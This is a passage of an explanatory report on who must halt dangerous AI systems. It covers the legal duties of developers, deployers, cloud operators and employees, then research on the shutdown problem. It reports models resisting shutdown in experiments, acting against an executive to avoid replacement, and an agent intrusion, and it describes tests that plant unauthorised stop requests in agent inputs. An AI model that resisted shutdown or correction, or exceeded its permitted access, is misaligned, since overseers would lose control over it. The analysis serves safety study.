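The best-known exception for a failure to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley campus that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take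 reasonable care to protect the victim. Depending on the facts, this might require warning the victim or calling the police. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Lawyers are now asking a federal court in California to apply this reasoning to OpenAI. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs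 team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI says this is false. It closed her account without contacting the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them.

Survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the provincial government have brought 41 suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. One plaintiff, the husband of a victim, had invoked the duty to protect third parties, and OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT was a licensed psychotherapist (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026; Field, *OpenAI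 Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). OpenAI also said that the shooter's account had not met its threshold for calling the police, and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

The point about the school may help OpenAI more than the point about the licence. Courts have found special relationships outside therapy, for example between employers and the employees they supervise, so the lack of a licence does not rule out a duty. But if nobody could have identified a victim, even a therapist in OpenAI's position might have escaped liability under the California statute. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's reviewers allegedly thought the threat credible enough to report, and that the police could have acted on it without knowing the target. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on other questions, including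 OpenAI's request to have the cases tried in British Columbia.

The danger at Tumbler Ridge came from a person who used an AI system, whereas a misaligned agent is itself the danger. A developer running such an agent owes a duty because it created the risk, so nobody has to prove a special relationship. The special-relationship exception matters more for a cloud operator whose customer runs the agent. In *Uccello v. Laudenslayer* (1975), a California appeal court held that a landlord had to protect visitors from a tenant's vicious dog if he actually knew of the dog and could have had it removed by ending the tenancy. A cloud operator is in much the same position if it has received a specific warning and its contract allows it to suspend the customer. A court would still be taking a considerable step if it treated rented computing power like rented property, and even then an operator without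 actual knowledge would owe no duty.

### Help begun and left unfinished

A stranger who starts to help may take on a duty to use reasonable care. Under the Restatement, the injured person has to show that the helper took on a task meant to protect someone, did it carelessly, and either increased the danger or led somebody to rely on the help. If the researcher tells the hospital's security team that he will get the cloud operator to suspend the machines, and the team waits for him, he can be liable for forgetting to call, although he would usually have had no duty to call if he had said nothing.

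The plaintiffs in one of the Tumbler Ridge suits argue that closing the account was this kind of careless help. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), the complaint calls the ban a one-off deactivation and cites an OpenAI help page that explained how to register again "immediately" with another email address. Van Rootselaar did open a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. A weakness of this undertaking claim is that an ineffective ban left the public no worse off than no ban, unless someone relied on it. The plaintiffs would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI's staff decided against calling the police because they believed the ban had dealt with the problem.

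After the first suits, OpenAI published a policy of notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", Bond reports. This makes reliance easier to prove in future cases, because a police force that knows of the policy might reasonably expect a call. Reliance would also be easier to prove against a developer that had publicly promised to halt any agent found outside its test environment.

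This exception gives companies a reason to limit what they monitor and promise, since a firm that never looks for danger undertakes nothing. Because liability also requires reliance or increased danger, a firm is not liable merely for trying and failing, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report threats. A reporting requirement would also cover firms that had promised nothing.

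### Warnings and recalls after sale

Manufacturers can owe a duty to warn about a danger that they discover after a product is sold. The Restatement's volume on products liability sets four conditions. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people who need the warning must be identifiable and probably unaware of the risk. The seller must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A duty to recall is much rarer. It generally arises only if a government body orders the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily and must then carry it out with reasonable care.

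Whether an AI model is a product is disputed. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "dynamic online service" rather than a static, tangible product, according to Infobae. If the court agrees, these duties may not apply to a model that a developer runs on its own servers. Yet such a model is far easier to withdraw than a physical product. Courts hesitate to order recalls partly because tracing goods in thousands of homes is expensive, but a developer can change or switch off a hosted model without tracing anyone. The courts' reluctance makes more sense for published weights, since the developer may not know who has them.

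A software recall also need not take a product out of use. When Tesla recalled some two million cars in 2023 over its Autosteer driving feature, it sent a software update that added restrictions and driver alerts, and every car stayed on the road, as Perez notes. The European Union's revised product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that still controls a product's updates can be liable for a defect that arises after the product is placed on the market. The directive does not directly order anyone to issue an update, but a manufacturer that neglects one may have to pay damages.

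A developer that sells or hosts a model is most likely to have these duties. A deployer that resells the model under its own brand may share them. A cloud operator that only rents out machines is less likely to have them, as is a researcher, because neither has sold a model.

### Duties written for AI systems

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains duties to act that apply even if no one has been hurt. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, and have yet to take effect. Article 20 applies to the provider, the firm that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. A provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that using the system as instructed may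 endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

"Reason to think" is a low threshold, and a deployer that waited for proof would be in breach. But suspending its own use doesn't stop other customers from using the system, and they may not know of the problem until the provider tells them. The two articles also impose no duty on some of the parties best able to halt an agent, such as a cloud operator that is not also a provider or deployer. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so article 20 would probably not have required OpenAI to halt its July tests.

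The legal provider can also change. Suppose a twenty-person recruitment firm adapts a general-purpose AI system to rank job applicants. Under article 25, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed what the system is for. The same happens if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the firm information and reasonable technical access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

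If the ranking tool starts sending applicants' records to outsiders, the recruitment firm has to correct or withdraw it. The firm can switch off its own tool, which may be enough to protect its own applicants, but it cannot retrain the underlying model, find out whether the fault affects other customers, or halt those customers' systems. The developer can do all of this but no longer has the duty to act, and a sentence in its terms of use may have released it even from helping the firm. The rule is defensible because the firm chose the risky use and the developer may never have heard of it, but it works badly when the fault lies in the model itself.

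Viet Nam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, avoids part of this problem. VGP, the government's news service, published a full translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When a serious incident occurs, article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly apply technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and cooperate in fixing it. An incident counts as serious if it causes or risks significant harm, for example to life, property or cybersecurity, so these duties can apply before any harm occurs.

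Vietnamese law also treats the company whose brand is on a system as its provider, whoever built it. A local company that sells a foreign model under its own name therefore has to suspend or recall it, even if it can only close its own access. Article 12 also names the developer, which keeps its duty after the rebranding. A Vietnamese deployer has less to do than a European one, since article 12 does not expressly require it to suspend use. Neither law settles what happens when the developer has published the weights and can no longer suspend the system.

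### Employees who see the danger first

Companies act through their employees, and the one who notices a problem often lacks the authority to halt the system. American federal law gives workers a limited right to refuse dangerous work. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen above a factory floor shortly after a colleague fell through the screen to his death. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them. It applies only when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury and there is too little time to have the hazard removed through official channels. Because the right covers only dangers to the workers themselves, it does not help an engineer who fears for a hospital's patients. Refusing to work would also leave the agent running.

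California's rule for oil refineries comes closer. Perez reports that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. No such rule covers AI companies. If one had covered OpenAI, the internal team that saw an agent using an improvised message board in May could have formally recommended halting the tests, and the person in charge would have had to accept or refuse the recommendation.

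In a French case, the courts went further and made raising the alarm compulsory. A doctor at a geriatric unit knew that several care staff were mistreating helpless patients, and he did nothing. A court first convicted him of failing to inform the authorities, but France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, quashed that judgment because medical confidentiality covered what he knew. The appeal court in Rennes then convicted him under article 223-6 of failing to prevent the offences and gave him a ten-month suspended sentence. He objected that he could not have stopped the staff because he had no authority over them. The judges answered that he could have asked the nursing supervisors to act and, if they did not, gone to the hospital's management. The Cour de cassation upheld the conviction, according to AP-HP's *Cour de cassation, 23 octobre 2013, n°12-80793* (2013).

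By analogy, an engineer in France who knows that an AI system is injuring people might not be excused by lacking the authority to switch it off. Confidentiality might not excuse silence inside the company either, since the doctor's duty was to speak to his own superiors. The analogy is weaker for an engineer who has seen only an ambiguous log, because the doctor knew of repeated offences by human colleagues over several years.

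SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Staff in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects only disclosure, so an engineer who shut down a model against instructions could not rely on it.

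### What outsiders may not do

An outsider who wants to do more than report a dangerous agent has to consider the law on computer intrusion. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act also prohibits sending a command that intentionally damages someone's computer without authorisation, and damage includes making a program or system unavailable. Anyone who breaks in to shut down another party's agent causes this kind of damage, whatever their motive.

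Hugging Face stayed within the law in July because it blocked the agents on its own machines. If it had disabled the computers they came from, it would probably have committed an offence against a company it had not yet identified. Using an AI agent for the counter-attack could increase the risk of prosecution, because, as Perez notes, an executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy concerns finding and fixing flaws, and it does not prevent the owner of a computer from suing.

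Cloud operators and model hosts have much more freedom, because they own the machines. If their terms of service allow them to suspend a customer or remove a file, they need no one else's authorisation. Their main legal risk is a claim for breach of contract from a customer who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

A defence of necessity might excuse an intrusion in an emergency. American courts that allow it generally require that the threatened harm was imminent and greater than the harm the defendant did, and that the defendant had no lawful alternative. Outsiders will usually fail the last requirement, because they could have called the hospital, the cloud operator or the police. The defence may not exist for this crime, because the Supreme Court left open in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) whether federal courts can recognise a necessity defence that Congress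 has not written into a statute.

German law is clearer. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act is lawful if it averts a present danger that cannot be averted otherwise, protects an interest that substantially outweighs the one it harms, and is an appropriate means. Suppose the researcher sees an agent altering patients' prescriptions and nobody at the hospital answers the phone. Using the exposed password once, to lock the account, might be justified. Taking down the cloud operator's network would be much harder to justify, because other customers depend on it.

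Someone who escapes punishment may still have to pay for the damage they caused. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it repeatedly against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that staying was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage. A company that wrecked a stranger's server to save its own could expect to have to pay too.

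Necessity also only permits an intrusion, and rescue statutes are unlikely to require one, because section 323c allows for other important duties and article 223-6 for risks to third parties.

### Duties by party

| Party | Source of the duty | Required act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own agent | Having created the risk | Take reasonable care to halt the agent and limit physical harm |
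| Developer that has sold or released a model | Post-sale duty to warn, if the model is a product | Warn users who can be reached; recall if a regulator orders it, or carry out with care a recall already begun |
| Provider, including a firm that rebrands or repurposes a system | EU AI Act, articles 20 and 25 (high-risk systems, not yet in effect) | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system; inform deployers |
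| Developer or provider in Viet Nam | AI law, article 12 | Fix, suspend or recall the system; notify the authorities |
| Deployer | Having created the risk; EU AI Act, article 26(5) (high-risk systems, not yet in effect); Viet Nam's article 12 | Take reasonable care; in the EU, suspend use and inform the provider and authorities; in Viet Nam, record, report and cooperate |
| Cloud operator | Any help it has undertaken; possibly actual knowledge combined with the power to remove the customer | Carry out the help with care; possibly suspend the customer |
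| Model host | No settled duty; possibly continued distribution after learning of the danger | Possibly remove the model from its platform |
| Employee | Article 223-6 in France, by analogy with the doctor's case; no general equivalent in American law | Raise the danger with supervisors, then with management |
| Unconnected researcher | Rescue statutes in countries such as Germany and France; none in most American states | Call for help when people are in danger |

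## How reliably AI systems can be shut down

A developer or deployer with a duty to halt an AI system can either tell it to stop or cut it off from outside, for example by cancelling its credentials. Cutting it off works only if someone controls every route the system could use, which OpenAI did not in July 2026. It therefore matters how reliably a system stops when people tell it to.

### The shutdown problem

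In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) sets out three requirements for a well-designed artificial agent. It should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Meeting all three at once is difficult. A program that does nothing, for example, will never interfere with its button, but it is not useful.

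The ban on causing shutdown exists because a system that wanted to be switched off might misbehave until someone switched it off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) leaves out this ban because he thinks it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. For instance, an agent that discovers it has been leaking a hospital's records ought to tell its operator, even though the operator will probably switch it off.

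Corrigibility requires more than shutting down on command. Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2015, also wanted a system to avoid deceiving its programmers, to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and to make sure that any new systems it creates accept correction too. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, found that no method proposed up to then met all of these criteria. They also noted that a system can obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If a hospital lets an agent run all its prescriptions and keeps no other way of issuing them, staff may not dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt therefore ask for a system that obeys, keeps its overseer informed enough to order a shutdown when needed, and can be switched off at any time without leaving people worse off.

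### Why a goal-directed system has a reason to stay on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch helps it succeed, even if it has no fear of death. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or almost any other goal, so many researchers expect capable systems to resist shutdown whatever task their designers give them.

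Thorstad objects that a system may have several goals. A machine whose goals are to fetch the coffee and to respect the wishes of the person who ordered it has a reason to stay on and a reason to stop, and Russell's argument does not show which is stronger. Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, would frustrate most goals, so a system with such goals would have its own reason to stop before causing one. Smaller harms may not give it that reason. If an agent exposes a hospital's password without hindering its own task, the task gives it no reason to stop.

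Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a more formal argument, based on how systems learn. They assume a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have made it perform well in training. In a situation that never came up in training, shutting down earns the most reward under some of these sets. But each of those sets has a counterpart that swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state the system can keep returning to. Under the counterpart, a system that gives enough weight to future rewards will stay on. If there are many such states, the sets that lead the system to stay on greatly outnumber those that lead it to shut down.

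Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and he thinks current AI models generalise in much the same way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour tells us little about how the agent will behave. Krakovna and Kramar's argument establishes that good behaviour in training cannot guarantee a clean shutdown in a new situation, but it does not establish how likely a failure is.

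### The Off-Switch Game

A system that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with a model called the Off-Switch Game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains and extends the model. In the game, the system's only aim is to satisfy a human overseer's preferences, but it does not know exactly what those preferences are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer either allow it or switch the system off.

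Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The overseer may also mistakenly block a good action or allow a bad one, at a rate of *e*.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) | 4 |
| Switch off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Defer to an overseer who errs at rate *e* | 0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−10) | 7 − 10*e* |

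Acting at once is worth 4, and deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 7, because the overseer blocks the action whenever it would do harm. If the overseer is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 6. If it is wrong three times in ten, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once. Above that error rate, the system does better by ignoring the overseer.

The limit of 0.3 equals the system's own estimate of the chance that its action is bad. In general, when gains and losses are equal, a system that would otherwise act has a reason to defer only if the overseer errs less often than the system expects to be wrong. A system that is 95% sure of its action will defer only to an overseer who errs less than 5% of the time, and a system that is completely sure gains nothing by deferring to anyone. This is a serious weakness, because people most need to stop a system when it is confident and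 mistaken. Carey and Everitt report that systems built on this principle may ignore instructions if they start from inaccurate beliefs or deal with a less rational human.

The system has less reason to act without deferring to the overseer when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action were worth −100 instead of −10, acting at once would have an expected value of −23, so the system would never choose it. Deferring would be worth 7 − 37*e*, so the system would do best to switch itself off if the overseer erred more than about 19% of the time.

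Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational person. With a person whose rationality is limited, it will do so only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what the person wants. They also find a problem with how developers commonly teach models human preferences, which is to make people pick the better of two answers. Someone who cannot compare the two may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The system then takes the person to be less rational than they are, which weakens its reason to defer.

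Overseers do make serious mistakes, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with the June alarm. But the game's most important assumption is that the system wants whatever the overseer wants. A misaligned system may want something else, and then the calculation gives it no reason to defer even to an overseer who never makes mistakes.

### What Thornley's theorems show

Thornley considers an agent that has its own goals and can influence its shutdown button. There is some chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can raise or lower that chance. His first theorem is that the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown.

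Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being switched off at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the off button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If the agent can reduce the chance of a press to 10%, the average rises to 9.4, so it will interfere unless doing so loses it more than 2.4 in value. If the difference between 10 and 4 were smaller, the agent would give up less to interfere, but it would still have a reason to make a press less likely. Only an agent that values the two outcomes equally has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

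The second theorem is that useful agents are rarely indifferent to being shut down. According to Benavoli and colleagues' summary, an agent is useful because it can tell better results from worse ones, and an agent that does this well enough for its job will, in many situations, also prefer either staying on or being switched off.

Thornley's remaining result, stated in the abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose two agents each gain one unit of value a day. The first values each day at half the day before, so everything after today is worth one unit to it. The second values each day at 99% of the day before, so everything after today is worth 99 units. If both were certain to be shut down tonight, the second would give up 99 times as much to stay on. But a company that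 wants an agent to manage a long project needs a patient one.

Most of Thornley's assumptions are ordinary rules of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. His dog would rather eat the revolting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to stay on, yet prefer to shut down once someone asks it to.

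An order to stop also gives the agent information about whether its action is bad. In the Off-Switch Game above, if the overseer errs one time in ten, the order raises the chance that the action is bad from 30% to about 79%. Going ahead is then worth about −5.9, so an agent that shares the overseer's aims will stop. If the overseer errs four times in ten, the chance rises only to 39%. Going ahead is still worth about 2.2, so the agent has a reason to disobey.

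Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that such training is necessary only if agents are already disposed to ignore people who emphatically ask them to stop. Their disagreement is about what training produces, so it cannot be settled by the theorems. Thorstad is concerned only with existential catastrophe, and he accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers act to prevent it.

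### Penalties for disobedience

Benavoli and colleagues prove that no finite penalty for ignoring an order to stop can guarantee that a system obeys, if the system simply adds the value of obeying to the value of its task. If it loses 1,000 points for disobeying, it will stop when finishing the task would gain it 900 points, but not when finishing would gain it 1,100. With a penalty of a million points, it would still disobey for a task worth more than a million.

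They conclude that the order to stop must have lexical priority, meaning that the system would rank every act that obeys the order above every act that does not, whatever the task is worth, just as a dictionary puts every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B. The priority also has to depend on what the person has said, because a system that always ranked being off above everything else would switch itself off immediately and do no work.

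A large penalty would be enough if developers knew the most that any task could be worth to the system, but they have no such figure for a system that learns its values from examples. Lexical priority is hard to achieve for a similar reason. Benavoli and colleagues admit that the idea is simple but would be difficult for a system to learn from data about people's preferences. Lexical priority would also make forged orders more dangerous. A system that put avoiding even a small chance of disobeying a genuine order above all its work would halt for almost anyone who claimed to be its operator.

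### Systems that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown an AI system's only final goal and putting obstacles in the way. In one of their examples, developers who fear that a system will learn to hack keep its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. Until the system can open the safe, it works for people, who have promised it access to the button in return. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off.

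Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing, and easier to reward in training. A system also cannot pursue shutdown to excess. A system told to make a thousand paperclips may keep making and counting them in case it has miscounted, but one that has shut down can do nothing further. Conitzer's version makes shutdown the primary goal and useful work the secondary one, and he compares it to a safety valve that opens when pressure gets too high.

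The main objection to giving an AI system the goal of being shut down comes from Soares and colleagues, who pointed out that the system would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. The quickest way might be to frighten them by threatening or causing harm. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem is not so serious, and that people could always let a system shut down at once when they see it trying to overpower them. That would end the danger, but only after the system had made its threat and possibly carried it out.

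Conitzer raises further difficulties with his own proposal. The system might start other powerful systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds, or put off shutting down while it prepares. People might also respond to a shutdown by switching the system back on and making the button harder to reach, which would defeat the purpose of the safety valve. OpenAI made a comparable choice when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

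Another approach is to make systems neutral about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid-shaped game, using rewards that gave them no preference between shorter and longer games. The agents learned to do almost as well as possible in whatever time they had, and to choose short and long games about equally often. Thorstad objects that such an agent will keep choosing the short game half the time even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Whether developers should accept this loss depends on how often systems would otherwise resist shutdown.

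### Shutdown resistance in experiments

The highest rates of resistance come from artificial settings. Perez reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of tasks and found that some resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs. Thorstad gives rates between 88% and 95% for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. In a study by Anthropic, leading models that faced replacement in a simulated company acted against the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs.

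Thorstad thinks these results are better evidence of unclear instructions than of a drive to survive. The models in Schlatter's experiment were solving maths problems, so disobedience could do no serious harm, and their instructions told them to finish. When the researchers added a request to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but was still 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by clarifying the instructions further. Perez is less reassured, because most models became more likely to resist when the same request was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over anything the user types. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but developers cannot assume that putting them in the system prompt will make them work better.

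Resistance is less common in ordinary work. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios that contained nothing harmful, and by Perez's account they misbehaved to avoid shutdown in about 16% of cases. That rate was among the lowest for any motive tested; the rate for saving effort was 26%. These figures do not measure how often deployed systems resist, because AI models wrote the scenarios and another model judged the answers.

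The newest results, from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), cover seven more recent models. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents and developers at work on computer tasks, and recorded how each model responded. They ran 63,000 tests, varying the wording and timing of the request, and gave the models a way to check that it came from the authorised operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on a set of software repairs, 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In an earlier round of tests, the models had no way to check the request, and most disobeyed more often. In some of these tests the researchers hid an unauthorised request in material that the agent would read, so the right response was to carry on.

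| Model | Failed to stop, request checkable | Failed to stop, no way to check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

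All the figures in the table are for Terminal-Bench 2. Anthropic's Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the request, but it ignored almost a quarter of the requests it could not check. The benefit of this caution is that it stopped for only one of the 32 unauthorised requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, whether or not the request was authorised. Perez describes a worse case outside the laboratory, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner.

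Models that could check a request did not always obey it. In the real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave reasons, some said that the request looked suspicious. Others said that the task came first, which was the stated reason for 26% of the failures in those sessions. Models that put the task first resemble Russell's coffee machine, though Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason may not be the real cause. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to stop kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

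Low failure rates can still matter when many agents run at once. If 1,200 agents, about as many as took part in OpenAI's July tests, were each asked once to stop, a failure rate of 0.3% would leave three or four running, and a rate of 11.7% would leave about 140. An operator could repeat the request or cut the remaining agents off. The experiment measured only how models responded to a request, so it did not test whether they would resist being cut off. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and outside judges recognised the benchmark tasks as tests more easily than they did the developers' sessions.

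### The record of real incidents

To see what happens outside experiments, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. They recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

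In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. If a company withdrew its product only after the harm was complete, that did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as the developer, 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 were court orders, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from a technical mechanism built into the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

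In all 972 incidents, the system could in principle have been stopped. In 340, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, an essential element was missing, which Perez classified as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and defendants challenged it as inaccurate and racially biased, and switching it off would have been easy, but the courts that heard the challenges let its use continue and nobody else intervened. An example of a technical gap is a 2016 incident in which a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping centre, because the technology to detect the danger in time did not exist.

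The proportions reverse for physical harm and for agentic systems. The missing element was legal in 92% of economic harm cases but only 20% of physical harm cases. It was legal in 87% of cases involving systems with no autonomy, but only 14% of those involving agentic systems. New legal powers alone would therefore have done little in most of the agentic cases, because nobody had the technical means to use them. But there were only 35 agentic cases, and of the 30 with a technical gap, only six involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots, which are hard to stop for different reasons, such as braking time.

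Perez also found that people stopped agentic systems more often than others, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. He cannot tell whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a driverless taxi run by Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed. Neither is a clear case of a system acting to preserve itself, since a car may misread a police stop and a correction may simply not work. But the data end before the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which Perez takes as evidence that strategic resistance now occurs outside the laboratory. He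 also notes that a more capable system may avoid misbehavior that people would notice, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that resistance is rare.

The other figures are also uncertain. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported, so the true share of dangerous systems that someone stops may well be higher than 20%. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which both models had agreed and changed his classification of five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake.

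The split between 506 legal and 126 technical gaps is less certain than the finding that most systems were not stopped. Perez has no measure of how far the two models agreed on the split. He also decided in advance to count harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. But he recorded that platforms have no reliable way to screen out such content beforehand, and giving that more weight would move many of the 506 cases into the technical group.

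## How the duty changes when a shutdown may fail

In 126 of the incidents that Perez studied, nobody had the technical means to stop the AI system, so it seems odd to say that anybody had a duty to do so. The principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, supports this reaction, since it means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A developer that has lost control of a misaligned system could offer the principle as a complete defence, but the strength of that defence depends on how the developer lost control.

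### Duties that nobody can carry out

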